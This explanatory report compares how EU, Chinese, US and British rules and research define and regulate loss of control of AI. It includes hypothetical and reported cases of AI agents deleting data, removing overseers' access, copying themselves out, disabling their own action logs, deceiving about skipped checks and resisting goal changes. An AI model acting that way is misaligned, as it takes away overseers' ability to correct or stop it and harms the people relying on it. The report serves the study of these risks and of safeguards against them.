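# How National AI Safety Standards Treat the Risk of Losing Control of AI

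## The kinds of rules and the bodies that write them

In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Governments and standards bodies have begun to name this risk in official documents, which differ widely in legal force. The European Union treats it most fully in a voluntary code based on a binding law. In China it appears mainly in frameworks and technical standards, in the United States mainly in state law, and in Britain mainly in the work of a government institute that tests models. A company that disregards the risk may be fined in one country but face no penalty in another, even if both countries describe the risk in nearly the same words.

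### Models, agents and open weights

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks. It may draft letters, write software and summarise medical papers, whereas an older system might only read licence plates or recommend films. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the term as a model that shows "significant generality" and can competently do many different kinds of task. Companies use these models to build products such as chatbots, and the Act puts different duties on the maker of the model and the maker of the product.

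A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Because that group keeps changing, lawmakers need a way to define it. Some US laws use the amount of computation that went into training. The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", and Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Act calls the large-scale risks specific to these capabilities "systemic risk". Usage also varies outside the law. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose systems as a whole.

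An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. While a chatbot suggests a train, an agent buys the ticket and books another train if the first is late. This means that an agent's mistakes are actions, some of which are hard to undo.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its parameters, the numbers that training produces, are public. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so a rule that requires a company to withdraw a dangerous model does little about them. Lawmakers have partly allowed for this. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they count as posing systemic risk (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*).

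### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. For example, a fraudster has a chatbot write a thousand messages in a bank's name, and the chatbot does what he asked. In an ordinary malfunction, nobody intends harm but the system makes a mistake, such as when a translation app turns "one tablet" into "ten tablets" on a medicine label. The user can switch the app off, and the maker can correct it.

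Loss of control begins when those remedies stop working. Suppose an office assigns an AI agent to cut its cloud-computing bill. The agent starts deleting accounts, and the manager orders it to stop. It continues because it has already removed her access as an unnecessary expense.

These categories overlap. A malfunction that nobody can halt becomes a loss of control, and a criminal can release an agent that he cannot call back. The distinction is still useful because the defences differ. Identity checks on customers, for example, may stop a fraudster but do nothing about an agent that ignores its owner's instructions. The EU AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" can cause confusion because it can include a customer's honest mistake. It covers any use outside the intended purpose that may follow from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems.

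### Who writes the rules

In the European Union, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and enforces the AI Act's rules on them. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and under Article 3 of the Act, every reference to the Office means the Commission. CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has drafted standards on AI since 2021.

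The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the country's internet. In 2023, it and six other departments issued China's first regulation on generative AI. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, turns such general rules into detailed requirements and writes many of China's AI safety standards.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes measurement methods and voluntary guidance. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models and works with the companies that build them. Britain's counterpart to CAISI is the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government's technology ministry. It evaluates models but is not a regulator. ISO and IEC, two international organisations of national standards bodies, publish joint AI standards for use in any country but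 cannot enforce them.

### From statute to test report

The table runs from the most to the least binding kind of instrument.

| Instrument | Status | Who writes it | What follows if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, such as the EU AI Act | Binding | A legislature; ministries may add regulations | Orders, fines or court action, as the statute provides |
| Mandatory technical standard, such as a Chinese GB standard | Binding | Government departments and a state standards authority | The company may not sell the product |
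| Standard that gives a presumption of compliance, such as EN 18286 in the EU | Voluntary | A standards body, at the government's request | The company must prove in another way that it obeys the law |
| Code of practice, such as the EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Independent experts, with comments from industry and others | The company must show the regulator how else it complies |
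| Recommended standard, such as a Chinese GB/T standard or ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | A national or international standards body | No direct penalty, unless the company has promised to follow it |
| Voluntary framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | A government agency or expert committee | No direct penalty |
| Test report, such as a UK AI Security Institute evaluation | Imposes no duty | An AI institute or an outside laboratory | No direct penalty, though regulators and customers may act on the findings |

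Rules with more legal force on this scale tend to contain less practical detail. The AI Act, for example, defines systemic risk in a single sentence. An engineer who wants to know which tests to run, and what result is bad enough to delay a release, has to look to rules with less legal force.

A rule's force also depends on how it is enforced. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, get access to the models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

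CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far worked mainly through technical talks with companies and kept its formal powers in reserve. It is doubtful that the Office has enough staff to do more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites findings by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

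### China's GB and GB/T standards

China has no comprehensive AI law. China Briefing reports that the government took one off its legislative agenda for 2025 and chose to use pilot programs, standards and narrower rules instead. China therefore relies on standards for much of its AI regulation. Mandatory standards have the prefix "GB", short for the Chinese words for "national standard", and recommended ones have the prefix "GB/T".

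The difference comes from the Standardization Law, last revised in 2017. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, provides an English text, *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 10 limits mandatory standards to a short list of purposes, including human health, the safety of life and property, and national security. Government departments propose these standards and organise their drafting, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves them or authorises their approval. Article 25 forbids companies to make, sell, import or supply anything that does not meet them. Article 37 adds penalties under product-quality and consumer law, an entry in the company's credit record and, in serious cases, criminal liability. One mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, already governs the labelling of AI-generated content. A standard on loss of control would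 fit the listed purposes just as well, so the law would allow China to make one mandatory.

Under the same law, the state only "encourages" the adoption of GB/T standards. But Article 27 requires companies to disclose which standards they follow, and their products must then meet those standards. Under Article 36, companies are civilly liable if their products don't. A Chinese company therefore faces little direct legal risk for ignoring a GB/T standard unless it has claimed to comply with it.

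TC260 also issues technical documents under its own name, which rank below the national standards. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) describes them as preparatory material or interim "quasi-standards". One of them, TC260-003, set security requirements for generative AI services in early 2024. The committee released a draft GB/T standard based on it that May, and the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025.

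The draft national standard was looser than TC260-003, the lower-ranking document that preceded it, so a higher rank does not guarantee stricter content. TC260-003 required companies that build on another firm's model to use only models registered with the authorities. The draft dropped this requirement after industry and many experts objected. TC260-003 also required services to cut off users who entered illegal or harmful requests three times in a row or five times in a day, while the draft let companies set the number themselves.

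A standard with "safety" in its title may not deal with loss of control. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, finds that China's generative AI standards reflect above all the leadership's worry about politically objectionable output. It also doubts how closely companies will follow them as they rush to release new models. The number of standards is also a poor guide to how much they address loss of control. China had 344 AI standards planned by December 2025, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026), but the programme ranges from computing hardware to industrial applications.

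### Harmonised standards and codes in the European Union

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. Experts who join through their national standards bodies draft the text in JTC 21, with Commission officials attending as observers, and CEN and CENELEC publish it. The Commission then checks the standard against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on, the law presumes that a company which follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities, who can still rebut the presumption but must show that the product breaks the law.

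Following a European standard gives a company a presumption of conformity with the Act only once the standard has been cited. EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, was the first standard written to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. In the three months between, following it brought a company no presumption. Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* calls a standard at this stage "merely a European standard".

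The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 already described how an organisation should manage its AI work, and European standards bodies can adopt ISO texts in full. The Commission still asked for a new standard because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management that the Act requires. Ziosi and colleagues also note that ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore weak evidence that a company can keep a frontier model under control.

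All the European standards now in preparation concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that serve as safety components in products. These standards cover human oversight, among other subjects. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models, but the Commission had not requested a standard for those models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated through that month.

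Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and civil society groups. The European Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the EU AI Act and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but the code gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the code explains that a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means and report its measures to the AI Office. Companies can choose how to show compliance, but the Act's duties apply whether or not they sign.

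### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The simplest way to make a voluntary standard binding is to write it into a contract. A hospital that buys an AI tool can require the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a supplier that lets the certificate lapse is then in breach of contract. Governments can do the same when they buy software. China's Standardization Law leaves the technical requirements for exported goods and services to the contract, so a Chinese developer with customers abroad may have to meet foreign standards that no Chinese authority enforces.

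In American and English negligence cases, a judge or jury may also look at published standards to decide what a careful company would have done. A developer that skipped a widely used test would have to explain why. Such evidence is not conclusive, and it counts for less where practice is still unsettled, as it is for loss of control. Chinese law works more directly, making companies liable if they fail to meet the standards they declare.

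Lawmakers borrow from voluntary texts or wait for them. The Chinese requirements for generative AI services began as a committee document and became a national standard that supports a binding regulation. In Europe, the law's dependence on standards has caused trouble because CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

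The delay was one reason the EU legislature changed its timetable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models did not depend on those standards and took effect in August 2026 as planned.

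## What counts as losing control of an AI system

A regulator can enforce a rule on loss of control only if it can tell which events the rule covers. Three hypothetical cases show how much researchers and engineers disagree about this.

A retailer asks an AI agent to clear out old files, and the agent deletes the customer database. An engineer notices, cuts off the agent's access within four minutes and restores the data from the previous night's backup.

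An AI company is testing a new model when the model copies itself to a server outside the company. Staff discover the copy two days later and shut the server down. They find no damage and no further copies.

Over ten years, a pension office has handed its calculations to AI systems from several suppliers. As far as anyone can tell, the payments are correct. But nobody on the staff understands how the systems work, and the office could not pay any pensions without them.

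### Control that people cannot regain

Many researchers start from a definition in a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio chairs the review, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated advisers to it. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described hypothetical scenarios in which general-purpose AI would "come to operate outside of anyone's control" and people would have "no clear path to regaining control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) revised the second part, describing regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible".

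The 2026 wording covers situations that people can still reverse, but only with great difficulty and expense. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deception, had pointed out that the earlier phrase, "no clear path", left it uncertain whether such situations counted.

The change also shifts the focus from what people know to how costly recovery would be. The 2025 wording arguably covers the two days when nobody knows about the copied model, because nobody then has a clear path to recovering it. The 2026 wording does not cover them, because shutting down one server costs little. Bengio and colleagues give no figure for "extremely costly", so cases in between are a matter of judgement.

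They also distinguish loss of control from the unintended behaviour AI systems already show. To cause loss of control, a system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud servers or permission to run code. The retailer's agent had enough access to do damage, but it did nothing to escape oversight, and one engineer could stop it.

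Not everyone has adopted the new wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of shared research aims, still refers to "no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prefers the new wording because it reserves "loss of control" for catastrophic and existential risks, which need a different kind of emergency response. This reasoning is not quite sound, since the definition is based on how hard it is to regain control, not on how much harm follows. According to a footnote in the same paper, even an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to catastrophe.

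*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, sets a lower threshold than the international definition. It describes an AI system that departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted results, or return the system to an earlier safe state. The international definition requires that the system be outside "anyone's" control. If a customer operating a system can no longer correct it but the supplier can, the case meets the think tank's definition but not the international one.

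### Apollo's three degrees

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades events instead of drawing a single line. Stix and colleagues place each event on two axes. Severity is the number of people an event affects and how badly it affects them. Persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system and halting any process it has set in motion. Repairs afterwards do not count. From these axes they derive three degrees:

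- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as in the extinction of humanity.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They based it on a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more. They adjusted that threshold for inflation, and they describe all their boundaries as approximate.

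To see what researchers mean by loss of control in practice, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios. Only 12 gave enough detail for an estimate of economic damage. Four of these ended in human extinction, and the others included pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure. The researchers converted each estimate into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

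This scale is logarithmic because the scenarios' losses range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. A database failure that costs $1 million would score 41, and the $1.4 billion boundary scores 62. The smallest scenario scores 71, which is above the boundary, so none of the 12 is a deviation, the degree to which most everyday incidents would belong.

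A larger weakness of the method is that it uses the same dollar figure for both axes. Stix and colleagues did this because the literature rarely gives enough detail to estimate persistence separately. They consider the two axes roughly equivalent for their 12 scenarios, but this would not hold for the copied model. A copy that nobody can find may be very hard to stop, but if it costs nothing in its first two days, the dollar figure would put it at the bottom of both axes.

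Stix and colleagues also left out the gradual disempowerment of people, which they considered too uncertain for their method. Their scale therefore does not cover the pension office case.

### A time limit for intervention

A definition can also depend on how quickly people can act. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies use coding agents on their own software. It defines loss of control in that setting as people's inability to "reliably constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm to the organisation or society. The changes may affect code, infrastructure, or the processes for testing and releasing models.

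Under this definition, people lose control of an AI system when they can't act soon enough to prevent serious harm, even if the loss is temporary and no harm occurs. If the copied model could have caused serious harm within two days, the company had lost control of it even though nothing happened. Whether the retailer lost control of its system depends on the backup. Four minutes was too long to save the original data, but the retailer still had time to use the backup to reverse the deletion before it ruined the business.

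Carlucci and colleagues built a model of a typical AI company from public documents and looked for ways its safeguards could fail. In one scenario, every part of the system works as designed, but staff give the command to stop an agent too late. The warning may have waited in a queue, or the company's approval procedure may have taken too long. The delay is a realistic concern because, according to the researchers, both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring in which staff review agents' work after a session has ended. By then, the company may have accepted the agent's code.

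The time limit makes the definition practical but also harder to apply. Carlucci and colleagues set no fixed number of minutes or hours, and a limit that suits a bank's payment system would not suit an archive, so two inspectors could disagree about the same incident. The researchers also had no access to any company's internal records, and they do not claim that the failures they describe have occurred.

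### The engineering view

In other industries, loss of control is often temporary. Stix and colleagues compared definitions across sectors and found that aviation authorities, for example, use the term for an aircraft that departs from its intended flight path. A pilot may recover from this in seconds.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering to AI. The method, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an organisation and its machines as one control structure. A controller, either a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives information about it. The controller must keep the process within set limits, called safety constraints, and has lost control if the process moves outside them.

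System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on this model. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, identify unsafe commands, and work out what could cause each one. A command may be unsafe because a controller gives it wrongly, too late or not at all.

In the case of the copied model, one safety constraint is that the model stays on the company's servers. The security team is the controller and relies on a log of outgoing traffic. The team could lose control because the log does not cover the test machine, because an alert goes to someone on holiday, or because everyone assumes the model cannot open a network connection. The model behaves the same each time, but each failure needs a different fix. Testing the model alone would not reveal any of these failures.

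The method also covers cases where control weakens without a breakdown. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that keeps granting exceptions to its access rules and removes alarms that have never caught anything, while the same few reviewers receive more and more code. Each decision looks reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards at once. The pension office could have reached its position in much the same way.

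Barrett and colleagues have so far worked out their approach in detail only for a simple structure. They have not fully covered systems with many AI agents or without a single controller, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people. The pension office is already a difficult case because it has several suppliers.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary technical specification published in 2024, treats controllability as a property that engineers can build into an automated AI system and then test. It covers whether operators can observe and change the system's state, how control passes between the machine and a person, and what resources that transfer takes. Controllability does not guarantee lasting control, because an owner who dismisses the only people trained to take over loses much of its benefit.

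### Harm, resistance and neglect

Barrett and colleagues found two views on whether loss of control is itself a harm. One is that losing control of an AI system is a harm because it causes psychological damage whatever else happens. The more common view treats it as a hazard, a state that can lead to harm, like faulty brakes in a car. The second view is more useful for safety rules because it lets an inspector act before an accident, without having to prove that anyone is distressed.

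Definitions also differ on whether the AI system must resist oversight for control to count as lost. Researchers call the loss of control active when a system behaves in ways that undermine human oversight, and passive when people stop exercising oversight because they rely on the system too much. The 2026 international report concentrates on active loss of control and discusses some forms of over-reliance under the heading of human autonomy.

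*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control broadly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A system can meet this definition just by being unpredictable, without seeking power, but the paper reviews evidence only on power-seeking AI. Even a reassuring result would therefore leave much of the defined risk unexamined.

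People can also give up control without meaning to. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety, reports that operators check an agent's work less critically once it has proved useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never intended to delegate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the result loss of control "to" AI, and distinguish it from loss of control "of" AI, where a system bypasses its safeguards. They compare this with the Soviet Union, where citizens first ceded control to a political system, and later nobody fully controlled that system.

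*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. People can lose control in this sense even if no AI system gains it, for instance when fake AI-generated evidence overwhelms a court. They can also keep it without directly controlling the AI.

Suppose parliament raises the retirement age. By this definition, the pension office is still in control if it can get its systems to apply the new rule correctly, although nobody on the staff understands how the systems work. If it cannot, it has lost control, even if every payment under the old rule was correct. Chin and colleagues add that control depends on whose goals are at issue, so a supplier may have full control of the software while the office has none.

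### The three cases compared

Stix and colleagues made a similar comparison using a real incident, in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. They concluded that the incident fits the wording of the EU's code of practice, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not fit the 2025 international definition, because regaining control was simple.

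The table applies the research and engineering definitions, none of which has legal force, to the invented cases.

| Definition | Deleted database | Copied model | Pension office |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | No | Arguably, until staff find the copy | Only if the suppliers have lost control too and there is no clear way back |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | No | No, unless other copies survive and are extremely costly to remove | At most as passive loss of control, which they discuss separately |
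| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | No, because the engineer stops the agent and restores the data | Arguably, until staff find the copy | As control lost "to" AI |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes, as deviation | Yes, as deviation if damage stays below about $1.4 billion | Outside the scale |
| Carlucci and colleagues, applied beyond AI companies | Only if the backup comes too late to prevent serious harm | Yes, if the copy could have done serious harm within two days | Yes, if staff could not correct a dangerous error in time |
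| Barrett and colleagues | Yes, for a few minutes | Yes, for two days | Yes, as a hazard |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, briefly and at a low level | Yes, as regards the goal of keeping the model inside the company | Only if the office can no longer set its goals or reach them |

The copied model is the hardest case to classify because the company may never be able to prove that no hidden copy is still running. Staff found no further copies, but if one is running, the incident they closed after two days may be a loss of control even under the narrowest definition.

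### Too broad or too late

The main objection to a broad definition is that it includes ordinary software failures. Chin and colleagues' examples include an airline chatbot that offered discounts against company policy, and they accept that loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. A US Senate bill proposed in 2025 would include any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Bollinger and colleagues observe that a chatbot that bypasses one of its restrictions and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown could both count as loss of control, though they need very different responses.

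The breadth of the definition also affects the figures that reach policymakers. Bollinger and colleagues cite a British project that searched more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts and counted 698 credible incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, between October 2025 and March 2026. In the same paper, published in June 2026, they write that nobody has confirmed a real-world case of the kind of loss of control they want to detect. Accurate news reports of these two findings could leave readers with opposite impressions. Stix and colleagues fear that repeated false alarms will lead people to dismiss the whole risk as speculation.

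Carlucci and colleagues propose limiting this problem by counting an ordinary software fault as a loss of control only if it plausibly weakens people's ability to intervene in time. By this test, the airline's discount would not count, but a fault that silenced the alarms on a coding agent would.

Defenders of broader definitions reply that a narrow one identifies the event too late. Often, people can find out that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible only by trying and failing. A company that had to report an incident only at that point would alert the authorities when they could do least about it. The problem is worse with slow dependence, since there may be no single moment when anyone would think to report it.

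In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug at Amazon's cloud-computing business decided to delete and rebuild a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. A narrow definition of losing control excludes this incident because people restored the service. But it is valuable evidence of what an agent may do with too much access, which matters for preventing worse incidents.

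Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5, so that officials can keep the strict meaning of loss of control and respond to early signs without calling each one a loss of control. At level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests, and at level 2 it appears in isolated incidents in real use. Level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm. The control mechanisms themselves have failed only at level 5, where attempts at correction no longer work.

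Apollo Research likewise recommends different legal duties for each of its degrees, so that governments neither overreact to small failures nor underprepare for serious ones. This is sensible, but damage in dollars would be a poor trigger for those duties, because on the first day the copied model has cost nothing. The company can already check whether it knows where every copy is running and how quickly it could shut them all down, and a rule based on those answers could take effect before any damage occurs.

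## Loss of control as a systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice names loss of control as one of these risks and explains what a company should do about it. EU law does not set an amount of damage above which an event counts as loss of control, or a time limit for regaining control.

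### What the AI Act requires

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk by three features. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which excludes dangers that weaker models also pose. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for example from one model to hundreds of products that other companies build on it.

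A company training a model on 10,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 29 days to pass 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

This threshold may soon cover far more models than the legislature had in mind. The nine experts who drafted the code's rules on systemic risk assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. But they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, in a statement introducing the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of their text. They want the Commission to raise the threshold, consider criteria other than computation, or give companies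 a quick way to contest the presumption.

The AI Act's articles do not mention loss of control. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The closest reference to loss of control is in Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk. Recitals impose no duties, but regulators and courts use them to interpret the articles.

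### The code's definition

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turned these general duties into ten commitments on safety and security in their chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Appendix 1.4 of the chapter defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists eight possible sources of the risk. The examples in the table are invented.

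| Source named in the code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | The model pursues something other than what people meant, or disregards what they care about | An agent assigned to reduce error reports deletes the reports |
| Self-reasoning | The model can reason about itself and its surroundings, including whether someone is testing it | It follows the rules only when it detects a test |
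| Self-replication | The model makes copies of itself | Staff shut down one copy while another keeps running |
| Self-improvement | The model increases its own abilities | Safeguards that worked last month no longer do |
| Deception | The model's behaviour systematically gives people false beliefs | It reports a safety check that it skipped |
| Resistance to goal modification | The model acts to keep its current goal when people try to change it | It restores its old instructions after an engineer edits them |
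| Power-seeking behaviour | The model acquires access, money or computing power that its task does not need | It gives itself administrator rights |
| Autonomously creating or improving AI models or systems | The model develops other AI without people directing the work | It trains a successor that nobody has tested |

Some of these are capabilities, or things a model can do, such as copying itself, and others are propensities, or things it tends to do when able, such as seeking power. None of them is a loss of control by itself. For example, a company that has one model train another under close supervision still controls both.

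The code's definition is broader than the one in the 2026 international report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. In the code, difficulty of reversal is only one of six characteristics that help a company decide whether a risk is systemic. A model that nobody could shut down for two days would therefore meet the definition of loss of control if the possible impact was large enough to be systemic.

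The definition fits gradual dependence less well. All eight sources are abilities or behaviours of the model, but a pension office that can no longer function without AI may be using models that work exactly as their makers intended. The code does list the level of human oversight among the wider sources of systemic risk. A company could assess such dependence separately, as a risk to society as a whole, but the code does not mention it specifically.

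### Why every signatory must assess it

Companies that sign the chapter search for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and judge for themselves which are systemic. Regardless of what they find, they must also assess four specified risks: loss of control, CBRN attacks or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A company that believes its model is too weak to escape control must support that belief with an analysis.

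The Code of Practice bases its list of four systemic risks on the Act's types of risk, on the nature and sources of systemic risk, and on "international approaches", citing Recital 110. Loss of control fits these criteria well because the risk grows with a model's capabilities, may develop faster than people can respond, and can be hard to reverse.

Loss of control differs from the other three risks in that it doesn't require a person to misuse the model. The code describes CBRN, cyber offence and manipulation as risks from "enabling" something, which usually implies such misuse. The categories can still overlap, since an agent that hacks its way out of a test environment is both a cyber risk and a control risk.

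For the four specified risks, a company must also define graded levels of danger, which the code calls systemic risk tiers. For other systemic risks, it may use a different measure if tiers are unsuitable.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company in Lyon has signed the code and is training Heron, a model that will work as an agent on customers' software. The company calculates that the training will exceed 10²⁵ operations and notifies the Commission. The company must then approve a Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before it puts Heron on the market.

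The Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in all its models. It covers when the company runs tests, which safeguards the results require, and who is responsible. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The AI Office gets access to an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days.

The company writes scenarios to identify how Heron might cause loss of control. In one, Heron finds a password in a customer's files and uses it to copy itself to an outside server. In another, the company has Heron write code for its next model, and Heron disables the program that records its own actions.

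The company then analyses Heron's capabilities, propensities and affordances, which are what a model's configuration and surroundings allow it to do. For the first scenario, it needs to know whether Heron can complete every step of copying itself, whether it tries to do so without being asked, and whether it has the network access and computing power to run elsewhere. These answers matter in combination because a model that can copy itself poses less risk on an isolated computer than on one where it has a customer's cloud password.

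The code requires state-of-the-art testing, and outside evaluators must normally take part. The company also looks at incidents involving similar models and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the result as a number or as a word such as "moderate".

The company has already set its tiers in the Framework. For the copying scenario, they might look like this:

| Tier | Test result | Response |
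|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heron completes some steps of copying itself, with help from a person | Staff review its logs every week |
| 2 | Heron completes every step alone on an undefended test network | The company blocks outside connections and monitors Heron in real time |
| 3 | Heron succeeds against the company's own defences in at least half of its attempts | The company does not release Heron |

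Heron completes every step alone on the undefended network. It succeeds in 30 percent of its attempts against the company's own defences, which puts it in tier 2. The company adds the safeguards for that tier and assesses the risk again. The company may continue developing, selling or using Heron only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting or withholding the model, and then repeat the assessment.

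The code's examples of safety measures include filtering outputs, widening access in stages, and defending against a model's ability to undermine its other safeguards. The security rules treat both AI models and disgruntled employees as possible insider threats. The company must keep a register of every device that stores Heron's unreleased parameters, and run Heron in a sandbox, an isolated environment that makes it harder for the model to copy itself out. These security duties end if the company publishes the parameters, and they do not apply to models that are less capable than a model anyone can already download.

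By the day of release, the company normally has to give the AI Office a Model Report. The report contains the company's reasons for finding the risk acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and the test results, with at least five random samples of Heron's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how the company plans to develop Heron over the next six months, including any use of other AI models in that work.

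The company must keep monitoring Heron after release. It may have to update its report after a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. While Heron is among its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months unless the model has not changed or one of two other exceptions applies. The public may see only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

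### Who sets the acceptable level

The company in Lyon chose every threshold in its table. The code requires measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It does not specify what a tier for loss of control should contain or which tier should prevent a release.

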